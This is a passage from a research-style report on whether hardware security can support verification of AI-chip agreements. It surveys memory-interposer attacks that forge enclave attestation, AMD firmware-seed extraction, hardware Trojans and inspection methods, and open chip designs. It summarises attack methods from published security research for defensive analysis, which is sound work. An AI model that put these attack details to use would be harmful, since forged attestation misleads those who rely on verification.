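Every memory module has a small chip that stores the module's size, which the processor reads when the server starts. This technique is about 30 years old and often carelessly implemented, according to heise online's article *BadRAM*. In a paper also titled *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) changed the stored size so that the module appeared to have twice its real capacity. The processor then had two addresses for each piece of memory and might guard one while the attacker used the other.

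*When Memory Lies*, an abstract for a talk on the attack, reports that the set-up was cheap, worked on common DDR4 and DDR5 memory modules, and let an attacker corrupt or replay encrypted data protected by SEV-SNP. The attacker normally needs access to the modules, although Shen and Qin note that some attacks of this kind work through software alone. Intel's server enclaves already had a defence. Their trusted firmware checks for duplicate addresses when the machine starts, according to *Rogue Memory*. AMD has since added its own start-up check.

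In autumn 2025, De Meulemeester and three colleagues at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM, an attack that evaded such checks. Their interposer, a device that fits between a memory module and its slot, created the duplicate addresses only after the server had started. This gave them read and write access to memory that SGX was supposed to protect, and the attack also worked against AMD's enclaves. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, put the cost of interposers for Battering RAM and another attack, WireTap, at $50 to $1,000, with Battering RAM the cheaper of the two.

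A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, an attack that records encrypted traffic without altering it. The team used it on a server with a third-generation Intel Xeon processor and recovered the processor's SGX attestation key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000 and the time at under 45 minutes. The team used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on enclaves for privacy, and received the secret seed that its nodes share. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity.

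### TEE.fail

Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with DDR4 memory. On 28 October 2025, the WireTap team published TEE.fail, which works on DDR5, the type in current servers. They demonstrated it on AMD Zen 5 and fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth Xeon generations and Xeon 6 as affected.

Chuang and colleagues built equipment to watch a memory connection for under $1,000, using tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand instruments that were not designed for memory this fast. They cite an estimate of around $170,000 for such equipment, which they attribute to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019). Operators of enclave networks can no longer argue, as they often had, that physical attacks need expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory.

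The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. A thief who broke into a data centre might not have that control, but a government that checks its own machines' reports before B sees them would. The Ritual engineer estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes, while *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) calls it a three-minute attack.

On the Intel server, the researchers extracted a key by observing only one signing operation. Intel certifies such a key for each machine, and it is used to approve the machine's attestation keys. The machine had Intel's best security rating, "UpToDate", so a customer who insisted on the latest fixes would have accepted it. With the stolen key, the researchers could approve their own attestation keys and sign any report on any computer. They produced a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at the highest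 trust level. If B expected a measurement beginning with 9f3a, A could put that measurement in the report whatever program it was running.

The team also passed Nvidia's attestation while running work with no protection, though it did not break Nvidia's chip. A customer has to check the AI chip and the host's virtual machine together, as the previous section explained. After forging the host's report, the researchers presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran a programming notebook and a chatbot interface outside any enclave, and both appeared to be protected. Ansari lists Nvidia's H100 enclave as needing research but considers it the most relevant one for AI governance because it is on the AI chip itself. That placement helps little when the host's report is forged.

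AMD's enclaves failed less completely. The newest ones hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from someone connected to the wires. The team recovered signing keys from a standard cryptography program inside a protected virtual machine, but did not obtain AMD's attestation key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that this kind of attack exposes attestation keys only if the processor keeps them in main memory, as Intel's processors do.

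For a treaty, the cost per machine matters more than the price of the equipment. Suppose A wants to forge the host reports for 10,000 AI chips, with eight chips to a server. It needs keys from 1,250 servers, which would take one technician about eight weeks at 15 minutes per server. At $100 an hour, labour and equipment would cost around $32,000, or $3 per AI chip, compared with the $5,000 assumed earlier for breaking into a sealed enclosure. This assumes that the servers are not sealed and that routine work would be as fast as the demonstration, but the attack would still be cheap for a state even if the estimate were a hundred times too low.

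### AMD's root seed, taken by software

Guards and seals can make it difficult to attach an interposer, but Shen and Qin needed no physical access to extract the root seed from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They needed administrator control of the server and a way to replace the firmware on its board, for which they used the server's remote management system.

Their attack has two parts. The first, MilanLaunchy, exploits a flaw that AMD briefly acknowledged in 2021. Milan processors check a signature on the encrypted firmware but not on the result of decrypting it, so an attacker who interferes with the decryption can make the processor run other code. AMD can't remove the flaw because it lies in a program fixed in the silicon, so it stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the version number, relying on its versioned keys to contain the damage.

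The second part, BadFuse, defeats this containment. AMD stores the root seed in fuses, tiny connections that can change only once. It had blocked later firmware from reading the fuses but not from writing to them, and Shen and Qin found two ways to use writes to work out the seed. With the seed, they could forge reports for any firmware version.

The researchers reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD asked them to keep it secret until 24 February, then until 12 May because the flaw also affected some of its Threadripper PRO workstation processors. They reported BadFuse on 8 April. On 29 April AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, since an attacker would first have to use MilanLaunchy, which relied on an already disclosed flaw. AMD described the attack correctly but overlooked why it matters. It had responded to the 2021 flaw by restricting attackers to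 old keys, and BadFuse removes that restriction.

The researchers demonstrated the full attack only on Milan. AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check the decrypted firmware, which blocks MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin list several other software attacks on SEV-SNP, including CacheWarp, which can roll back a virtual machine's data, and EntrySign, which lets an attacker load unauthorised microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a processor. AMD released updates in response to those attacks.

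In 2021 Robert Buhren and colleagues had already obtained the seeds of three AMD generations, including Milan, by disturbing the chips' voltage. A guard who kept people away from the server would have stopped them, but would not stop an administrator at a keyboard, and B's cameras and seals would show nothing unusual. A could also extract the seeds before B's inspectors arrived and use them for as long as B accepted reports from those chips. The only safe course for B is to reject all reports from Milan chips.

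### What the chipmakers had promised

Intel and AMD do not regard the attacks on memory as failures of their products. Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that it had described the limits of its server encryption in 2021. The encryption gives limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against an attacker with physical access. Intel therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, the usual public identifier for a vulnerability, and it took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD also called physical attacks out of scope in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no mitigations.

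The reply is fair but incomplete. Both companies had published these limits before the attacks, and the limits are acceptable for an ordinary cloud customer such as Lena. The Ritual engineer quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on making Google's enclave firmware more transparent. She called it a bad idea to try to remove the host from the circle of trust, and saw the technology's real purpose as making "compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive".

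Some enclaves were once meant to resist physical attackers, though. The 2019 memory-bus paper described a threat model in which the attacker could observe or tamper with anything outside the processor package, and SGX on PCs had protections against such an attacker. Chipmakers promised less when they moved to servers, but many people kept relying on the older promise. Schneier argues that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". In their conference slides, De Meulemeester and colleagues summarise the sales pitch as locking out the cloud provider, which has physical access.

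Some blockchain networks relied on that pitch to avoid having to trust the people operating their machines. They let anyone join with a machine that could produce a valid attestation, wherever it was. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key directly from a Secret Network enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key. They also showed how a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, could trade ahead of its users without being noticed. Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had attacked a laboratory copy and that its production system had a different security model and needed no changes.

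According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so. A treaty that relied on attestation alone would repeat the mistake of the networks that had no such restrictions, and it would face a much more capable operator.

### Repairing the encryption

The direct remedy is to restore the protections that server enclaves dropped. Intel says microcode can't change how its current processors encrypt memory, so the flaw will last as long as the hardware. Intel offers an optional integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, which helps against attacks that use duplicate addresses, such as Battering RAM. It does not stop TEE.fail, because that attack only needs to read memory.

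Software can hide some repetition in the meantime. A comment under Schneier's post quotes a proposal to fill half of each 128-bit block with a 64-bit counter before encryption, so that the same data no longer produces the same ciphertext. The protected data would then take up twice as much memory. Programmers would also have to arrange their data this way throughout, which is realistic for a small signing program but much less so for a training run.

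New processors could use stronger encryption for all their memory. Chuang and colleagues say that doing this for terabytes still needs research, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for robust hardware fixes. Unlike the other remedies, stronger encryption would make B less dependent on A's guards. But it would protect only the memory outside the processor, so A could still attack the chip itself with the methods described earlier.

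### Vouching for the building

Most of the other remedies try to establish that a machine is somewhere safe, which ordinary attestation can't do. The Ritual engineer points out that Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, so anyone could run it in a basement on a suitable Intel processor and get a report that looks as if it came from Google's data centre.

An approved list is the simplest fix. Each processor's evidence includes a permanent or semi-permanent identity, so a customer can refuse any processor that isn't on a list of machines in secure places. A key stolen from a machine that isn't on the list doesn't help an attacker, because the chipmaker's certificate ties the key to that machine. In a related Intel scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, a machine's owner signs a statement that the machine is theirs.

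*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, October 2025) describes a method that links the enclave's report to a second one from a Trusted Platform Module that the cloud company has certified. If both reports come from the same physical machine, the customer knows that the program is running in that company's data centre. The researchers built the system on Intel servers in Google's cloud and proved that, under their assumptions, even malicious host software can't combine reports from different machines.

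One of those assumptions is that the data centre is a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". Rezabek and colleagues reason that a cloud company caught opening its customers' servers would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. That is a reasonable assumption for a bank renting servers from Google, but it would be a poor one for B if the data centre belonged to A's government or to a company that A could command. The Ritual engineer makes a similar point about American national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to reveal the demand. The US government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. A government might be able to get what it wants through a legal demand to the cloud company, without physical access to the servers.

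The module that provides the second report can be another weak point. In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) used a cheap interposer to undo the limit on password guesses that such modules enforce in PCs. This cut the time needed to find a four-digit Windows PIN from 69 days to 40 hours. None of the companies they informed committed to fixing the underlying flaws. They tested PCs with modules implemented in firmware, so the result doesn't carry over directly to Google's servers, but it is a reason not to make a treaty depend on a module that A possesses.

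Sakurai's TEE Anchor, from September 2026, does not need the extra module. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate for the processor's identity, and the customer compares this with the identity in the attestation report. The comparison adds about 5 milliseconds on Intel servers, and the prototype handles Intel, AMD and Arm enclaves. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chipmaker. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines, which the organisation must guard itself. If A signs the certificates, B learns only that the machine belongs to A, which B already knew.

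The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to what B needs. It plans a shared register for participants who don't trust each other, in which entries need a majority vote. Of its three planned levels of checking, only the lowest was in use by 2026. At that level, human witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls a particular processor. Visiting every processor is slow, and witnesses can't confirm what happens after they leave. The highest level would add continuous monitoring.

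B could use certificates like TEE Anchor's, signed jointly by its own inspectors and A's, for machines they had examined and sealed together. If a seal broke, the inspectors would withdraw that machine's certificate. B would then have some reason to trust the signature, but that trust would depend on the seals and the inspectors, and would cover only what happened after the sealing. A processor would still get a certificate if A had copied its keys beforehand or someone had altered its circuits at the factory.

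## Can inspection reveal a chip altered at the factory?

If someone puts a hardware Trojan into a chip before it leaves the factory, none of the protections described so far will expose it. The enclosure protects the Trojan along with everything else inside, and the chip still signs its reports with a genuine key. B would have to inspect the silicon itself to find the change.

### Where Trojans enter and how big they are

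How an inspector should examine a chip depends on when the attacker made the change. If someone added a Trojan to the design source, the layout file contains it too, so the finished chip matches the file and comparing the two won't reveal the Trojan. Finding it requires examining the design, which is easier if the designer has published it.

An attacker can also alter the finished layout file on its way to the foundry or in the foundry's storage. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that this may take only one person with access to the files. The rest of the staff would follow their normal procedures and unknowingly produce the altered chip. A dishonest foundry can also change the manufacturing process itself. B can look for such changes by comparing the chip with the designer's original file.

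An ordinary X-ray might expose a chip that a packaging firm had swapped or added. According to Huang's *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), it shows the size of the silicon and the position of the connecting wires, but very little of the transistor pattern.

Many Trojans have a trigger, which detects some rare event, and a payload, which does the damage. The trigger often takes up most of the space. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) write in *A2* that a conventional trigger, which counts events digitally, needs hundreds of logic gates. A gate is a circuit that performs one elementary operation, and a large chip has many millions of them. The smallest published Trojans add one gate or none.

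These examples come from researchers. As of 2013, nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in a real product, according to *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* by Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues. That could mean they are rare or hard to detect.

### Why ordinary testing misses them

Manufacturers test chips by feeding them inputs and checking the outputs. The tests are meant to find manufacturing defects, so the software that generates them is built to exercise as many of the designer's gates as possible. It isn't built to target the Trojan's gates because, as Becker and colleagues explain, the tester doesn't know what they look like.

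Testers are unlikely to trigger a Trojan by chance. If it activates only on one particular 64-bit number, trying every possible number at a billion inputs a second would take about 585 years. An attacker could also make the Trojan require several unlikely events in a row.

Some chips test themselves when they start up. But an attacker who can alter the chip can alter the self-test too, or design the Trojan to pass it.

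### Changing the doping, or adding one gate

Becker and colleagues showed that an attacker can alter a chip by changing only its doping. Doping is the step in making transistors where a foundry adds small amounts of other elements to parts of the silicon. It gives each part either extra electrons or a shortage of them, which determines how that part conducts. Using the wrong type of doping in a few places can make a gate's output stick permanently at 0 or 1 without moving any wire or visible shape. The researchers had to change only 4 of the 32 transistors in a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit.

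They designed such a Trojan for a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces 128-bit numbers, which programs use as keys. The Trojan fixes most of the bits from which the generator computes these numbers, reducing the possible results from 2¹²⁸ to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, few enough for an ordinary computer to search. The output still passed the standard statistical tests for randomness, because the generator's last step is encryption, and encrypted data looks random. An attacker can also get the Trojan past the generator's self-test, which checks a 32-bit checksum, by simulating a few billion choices of fixed bits to find one that gives the expected checksum.

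They also claimed that optical inspection could not detect this kind of Trojan. A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope could. The microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the chip's surface. The doping affects how easily other electrons flow in to replace them, and regions where they flow in easily look brighter. On a test chip whose cells differed only in their doping, the researchers could tell all the doping combinations apart.

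Inspection is difficult because it takes so many images. The differences are visible only at high magnification, so inspectors may need 16 times as many images as for a layer of wiring. Sugawara and colleagues calculated that 77 images would cover a small encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates at the magnification used for wiring, so checking it at the higher magnification could take up to 1,232. Their test chip was also an old type, with features many times larger than those of a current AI chip.

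Doping Trojans can use only the circuits already on the chip, which makes a complicated trigger hard to build, so ordinary tests are more likely to set them off. Yang and colleagues made a slightly more visible change to get a much better trigger. They added one small cell to an empty part of a finished layout, with a capacitor that collects a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches between 0 and 1. Ordinary software seldom switches that wire, so the charge leaks away. A program written to set off the Trojan switches the wire rapidly until the capacitor is full, and the cell then changes the bit that determines whether a program has full control of the processor.

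The researchers had the chip manufactured partly because existing design tools could not simulate a circuit that is half digital and half analogue. The chip used an open-source processor called the OR1200. The attack worked, and a varied set of ordinary programs did not trigger it. But the Trojan occupies a spot where the designer's file shows no working circuit, so an inspector with a microscope might find it.

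### Forty planted changes

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports the best public test of such an inspection. The test covered four chips from successive manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean smaller transistors.

The researchers couldn't put Trojans into finished chips, so they altered the layout files. Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips during his doctorate, made ten changes at random positions in each file. Four imitated adding a cell and six imitated replacing one cell with another. His colleagues then had to find every place where the chip and the file differed, without knowing what had changed or where. There were 40 changes among 3.4 million cells.

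Researchers removed silicon from the back of each chip until they reached the lowest layer, which contains the cells, and photographed it with a scanning electron microscope. Software matched the images to the layout file and cut out each cell. It checked for added cells by looking for vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots, where the file showed only filler. It checked for replaced cells by comparing each one with a reference image of the type named in the file.

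| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.1 mm² | 1.8 mm² | 1.1 mm² | 1.0 mm² |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

The inspection found 37 of the 40 changes, including every added cell, but missed three replacements on the 28 nm chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells, which is few enough for a person to check by eye. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. On the smallest chip, one speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

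These results are encouraging, but Moos chose his replacements at random, whereas an attacker would choose cells that are hard to tell apart. The images also showed the cells but not the wiring above them, so they could not have revealed a Trojan that changed only the wiring.

The researchers expected to find the missing three with a cleaner room, a microscope designed for chips, and machine learning. They published all their images and files so that others could try.

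### Cells that look alike

In March 2026, Dorschel and colleagues, who included several of the original researchers, re-examined those images. They wanted to know whether the 28 nm chip had been difficult because the images were poor or because its cells look alike.

To separate the two, they reduced each type of cell to a map of its vias. They lined up 50 examples of each type and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. Then they compared every pair of cell types that had the same width but different functions, and scored each pair by the proportion of vias that matched. In one illustration, 12 of 16 vias match, for a score of 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

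They used these maps to find all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first study had missed. They did not retest the added cells. The false alarms in this table are for replaced cells only.

| Chip | Pairs with identical via patterns | False alarms, 2023 method | False alarms, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 1 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0 (closest pair: 0.97) | 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 1 | 11 | 16 |
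| 28 nm | 5 | 343 | 91 |

On the 65 nm chip, the software misidentified bright blemishes as vias. The older method works better on such images, so the researchers suggest using both methods.

The identical pairs are a more serious problem. Most of them consist of a cell and its logical opposite. Four of the five identical pairs at 28 nm were a buffer, which passes on the bit it receives, and an inverter, which flips it. The fifth pair, and the one at 90 nm, were an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they are the same. At 40 nm the pair was a cell that supplies a constant 1 and a cell that supplies a constant 0. The new method would also have missed a swap between such cells, but none of Moos's random replacements was a swap of this kind.

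Dorschel and colleagues designed a Trojan for Ibex, an open-source processor core, to find out what an attacker could do with such swaps. They replaced three cells in a 65 nm version and two in a 28 nm version, without moving any wires. The circuit that checks whether a program may perform a protected operation then always allowed the operation, so any program could read secret keys. They did not manufacture the chips. This Trojan has no trigger, so a test that attempted a forbidden operation would expose it. Adding a trigger would require replacing many more cells, which would give inspectors more to find.

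### Why better images may not be enough

Even a perfect image of the vias can't distinguish two cells whose vias are in exactly the same places. The 90 nm chip had such a pair, even though its images were good. Cells were also much more similar on average at 28 nm (0.50) than on the three older chips (0.35 to 0.37), even after averaging had removed most of the noise. Dorschel and colleagues suggest that tighter packing forces cells into more regular patterns, and they predict the problem will get worse in newer generations. That is plausible, but they examined only one set of cells at 28 nm and none at smaller nodes.

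They doubt that photographing the lowest layer of wiring instead would help much, because a cell and its opposite have their contacts in the same places there too. The 2014 experiment suggests that imaging the doping could distinguish some of the pairs, but doing this with uniform quality across a whole chip would be expensive.

Avoiding the cells in the first place takes far fewer resources. Designers can set their software not to use them, since there are usually several ways to build the same logic. The researchers excluded nine types of cell from the 28 nm version of Ibex, which increased the circuit's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%, and affected timing by 0.047%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer look like any cell that belonged in the design. The researchers also want foundries to give each type of cell a unique via pattern.

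For a treaty, A and B could examine a foundry's cells together before anyone designed the chip, and they would need to examine each set of cells only once. This wouldn't help with chips that already exist.

The remedy also assumes an attacker who only replaces cells with others from the foundry's standard set. Dorschel and colleagues chose that assumption because they consider an unrestricted attacker impossible to defend against in practice. It fits a spy who has obtained the layout file, but fits less well if A's government controls the foundry, since the government could then change the doping or other steps of the process.

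### X-rays, infrared light and power measurements

Preparing a chip for the electron microscope destroys it, so B has to assume that the chips it uses are the same as the ones it examined. An audit's designers would have to work out how many chips B needs to examine. Other methods leave the chip intact, at least in principle, but provide less detail or coverage.

| Method | Smallest detail | Cost | Is the chip destroyed? | Coverage |
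|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | single cells and their vias | expensive equipment, and one to two days for 1 to 2 mm² | yes | every cell, on a sample of chips |
| X-ray ptychography | about 4 nm | needs a particle accelerator | not in principle, though the finest images need a small piece cut out | all layers, but of a tiny area |
| Infrared inspection (IRIS) | about 1,000 nm | from about $180 for the camera | no | large blocks, on any chip with its back exposed |
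| Power measurement | no image | cheap equipment, minutes per chip | no | whatever the chip does during the test |

In X-ray ptychography, a computer reconstructs an image of a chip from the way it scatters a very fine X-ray beam. Researchers at the Swiss Light Source, a ring-shaped accelerator the size of a large building, used this method in 2017 to map a chip's wiring in three dimensions. By 2024 they could resolve details of about 4 nm, on a sample a few micrometres wide. Huang objects that few such machines exist, and that a chip sent to one passes through many strangers' hands in transit. B could have its own staff carry the chip, but not if it wanted to check thousands.

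bunnie studios' *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* demonstrates a technique that Huang, an American hardware designer known as "bunnie", developed so that people could inspect the actual chip they rely on without removing it from its circuit board. An ordinary digital camera with its infrared filter removed can detect some of the infrared light that passes through silicon. The demonstration uses a $180 camera, whereas commercial instruments for the purpose cost six or seven figures. The camera's images are detailed enough to identify blocks such as memories and measure their size, but a single gate on a 28 nm chip is smaller than one pixel.

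Huang therefore proposes combining IRIS with a self-test. Normally a Trojan could include extra circuitry that supplies the right answers to the test. He would have the test mix in some of the chip's internal state, so that faking the answers would take enough extra circuitry to show up in infrared. He roughly estimates that a few bits of state would be enough at 28 nm, and that newer generations would need more. IRIS can't detect changes in doping. Huang wrote that electron microscopes can't either, but images that Sugawara and colleagues took nine years earlier show that they can.

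Power measurements, which attackers use to extract keys, can also reveal that a chip is doing something unexpected. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, trained a machine learning model on 1,600 power recordings of a small microcontroller running normal encryption software. When set to give false alarms on 1% of normal recordings, the model flagged 93.2% of the recordings from a tampered version.

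This provides little evidence about hardware Trojans so far, because the researchers tampered with firmware. They also used a single chip in a single session, so they did not have to distinguish tampering from ordinary differences between chips. The model flagged 99.8% of recordings with an added delay, but only 53% of those in which one output bit had changed. It flagged none from a firmware version with a hidden command, because the test never used that command.

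It did flag every recording from a version whose trigger was supposed to react to only one value of the first input byte. It may have detected the extra instructions that checked for that value, which a Trojan built into the silicon would not need.

### How far away are AI chips?

In the 2023 study, imaging 0.96 mm² of a 28 nm chip took 36 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph all 814 mm² of Nvidia's H100. The H100's features are much smaller, and if the pixels had to be half as wide, inspectors would need four times as many images and 14 years. A state could finish in a year with 14 microscopes, but it would have examined the cells of only one chip.

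Checking the false alarms would be manageable by comparison. On a chip with a billion cells, the software would wrongly flag about 62,000 at the rate Dorschel and colleagues achieved at 28 nm. A person who spent a minute on each would need around six months. We don't know whether that rate would hold for cells several generations newer, or how many of those cells would have an identical opposite.

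Methods that don't destroy the chip are further from being able to do this. Ptychography images samples a few micrometres across, so it would need tens of millions of them to cover an H100. IRIS can image the whole chip once the cooler is removed, but each pixel would cover roughly 125 transistors, so it wouldn't reveal a Trojan like the one Yang and colleagues built. Becker and colleagues wrote that comparing the power use of a suspect chip with that of a clean one typically reveals only Trojans larger than about a ten-thousandth of the design, which on an H100 would be 8 million transistors. The comparison also requires a chip that B already knows to be clean.

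Inspection is much more likely to work on a small chip like FlexHEG's guarantee processor. If it were about the size of the 28 nm test chip, one microscope could photograph its cells in a day and a half. Its designers could also choose an older manufacturing generation and leave out the look-alike cells. B would then have good evidence about the processor that counts the computation, but not about the AI chip beside it, which could still contain a switch that shuts down B's data centres.

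## Does publishing a chip's design make the chip trustworthy?

Comparing a chip with its layout file won't expose a back door the designers put there themselves, so B's experts also need to read the design. Publishing the design makes the chip trustworthy only if outsiders can examine all of it, they find its flaws, and the factory builds the design they examined.

### How much of an "open" chip is open?

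OpenTitan is a root of trust that Google and its partners developed over seven years. In March 2026, Google announced that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale (*OpenTitan shipping in production*, 2026). The Taiwanese firm Nuvoton makes the chip, and the non-profit lowRISC maintains the design.

Caliptra is a root of trust that companies build into their own data-centre chips, so it is the closest of these projects to AI hardware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started it in 2022. FOSSi Foundation's *First Speakers Confirmed for Latch-Up 2026* (2026) reports that engineers are adapting parts of OpenTitan for Caliptra.

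The Baochip-1x is a small general-purpose processor with security features, sold on a $9.50 circuit board. Huang, who developed the IRIS method of infrared inspection, chose its processor cores.

| Layer | OpenTitan | Caliptra | Baochip-1x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design source | mostly open | open, but the chip around it usually isn't | open for every block that computes |
| Firmware | core firmware open | open for the Caliptra block | bootloader and operating system open |
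| Memory blocks | open models of closed blocks | the chip's maker supplies them | closed |
| Analogue parts | open description, closed circuits | the chip's maker supplies them | closed |
| Standard cells and foundry process | closed | closed on commercial AI chips | closed (TSMC, 22 nm) |
| Design tools | mainly commercial, closed | mainly commercial, closed | mainly commercial, closed |

A fourth project, TROPIC01, shows why buyers should ask about each layer separately. Its maker, Tropic Square (2020), set out to create "the very first fully auditable and transparent secure chip". "Auditable" could mean anyone can download the source, or only that the company will show it to selected customers. Either way, the company may not have the right to publish blocks it buys from others.

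The closed layers matter a good deal for security. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* describes a block that contains the clocks, voltage regulators, random number generators and sensors for physical attacks. A weak random number generator can compromise every key the chip makes, as Becker and colleagues showed with their doping Trojan. OpenTitan's public design represents one-time-programmable memory with a simulation model, which lets people test the rest of the chip but doesn't show them the circuit in the silicon.

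B would need the finished layout file to compare with its microscope images. The manufacturer can't simply publish that file, because it contains standard cells that foundries usually share only under confidentiality agreements. Even with Caliptra, which would be an open root of trust inside an otherwise closed AI chip, B would have to check that the root controls the parts that matter and isn't the kind of decoy that Baker and colleagues warn about.

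### Why the Baochip-1x is "mostly open"

In *Baochip-1x*, a post on his bunniestudios blog, Huang calls the chip "mostly open" because anyone can inspect everything that can compute on data. The closed parts include the bus that connects the blocks, the USB interface and the analogue circuits. He describes them as effectively wires, since whatever goes in at one end should come out unchanged at the other. People can test that from outside, but he admits that they can't definitively rule out a back door in parts they can't inspect.

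He could have waited for a fully open chip, but he estimates that a competitive open-source chip industry could be more than a decade away. The open manufacturing processes available to him had features of 130 nm or larger. A chip made with them might run at dozens of megahertz and have a few dozen kilobytes of memory. The Baochip-1x runs at 350 megahertz and has 2 megabytes of memory.

He also didn't control the whole design. The company CrossBar paid for the manufacturing masks, and Huang added his processor cores to unused space on its chip. CrossBar's version uses a closed Arm processor, which is also in the Baochip-1x but permanently disabled. Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x* calls such parts "dead silicon" and says that selling one chip as several products this way is standard practice. Buyers still have to trust that the Arm processor can't be turned back on.

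The package leaves the back of the silicon visible to infrared light, so owners can look at their own chip with a modified microscope camera. In bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), Huang explains how these images help owners find hidden memory. Someone could add a few kilobytes of memory without making the chip noticeably larger, along with a circuit that reveals the memory only after receiving a secret sequence of numbers. Software that scanned the chip would miss the hidden memory, and malicious code stored there could survive when the chip cleared its known memory at start-up.

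Even the smallest memory block is easy to see in infrared, so an owner can count the blocks and compare them with the source code. An extra column in an existing block would also be visible, but an extra row might not be. In one of the blocks Huang examines, a row holds four 32-bit words, or 16 bytes, which is enough for one 128-bit key. He thinks somebody with the right access at the foundry might be able to hide an extra row. Inspection therefore reduces the memory an attacker could hide from kilobytes to a few dozen bytes at most, and the attacker would still need to hide the circuitry that used it.

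### Who reads the design?

A reader called Zach went through the published source and wrote, in a comment on Huang's announcement, that CrossBar's AES encryption circuit had weak masking. In a real circuit, signals reach a gate at slightly different times, so its output may flicker before settling. These flickers can depend on both parts of a masked secret at once, and so leak it. Researchers had known about this since 2005. OpenTitan uses a newer technique, domain-oriented masking, in which registers hold signals back until they have settled. Huang replied that he had neither designed nor reviewed the circuit.

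In April, CrossBar's chief executive answered published criticism of the same circuit. Davis (2026), in *Response to Recent Commentary on the CrossBar SPU*, wrote that no current application used the circuit and agreed that stronger masking would be better. He also argued that an attack would be difficult because a gate in CrossBar's chip uses about 300 times less energy than one in the much older type of chip that researchers had attacked. The lower energy use protects the chip less than that figure suggests, because some of the noise that hides the signal comes from other gates on the same chip, which also use less energy. Davis conceded that an attacker could make up for a weak signal with more recordings. Nobody had demonstrated an attack on the chip.

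Zach could find the weakness because the source was public, but by then the circuit had already been fabricated. Davis thanked the critic and remarked that "community examination only works when there is actually a community that actually examines". A treaty could not rely on a few enthusiasts reading the source in their spare time, so A and B would have to pay people to examine it.

Publishing a chip's design makes it easier for researchers to find weaknesses. In 2025, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh of Florida Atlantic University attacked the circuit that Caliptra uses for signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. They loaded the public design onto an FPGA and recovered the secret keys from 10,000 recordings of its power use, so they didn't need a finished product from any of the companies involved.

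However, open blocks are not necessarily better made than closed ones. Huang used an open-source bus in the parts of the Baochip-1x he was responsible for. It had several subtle bugs, and one reached the finished silicon, so the chip has to restart itself once when it boots. CrossBar had insisted on a proven closed bus for the rest, and the chip probably wouldn't have worked without it.

### What a proof can and can't cover

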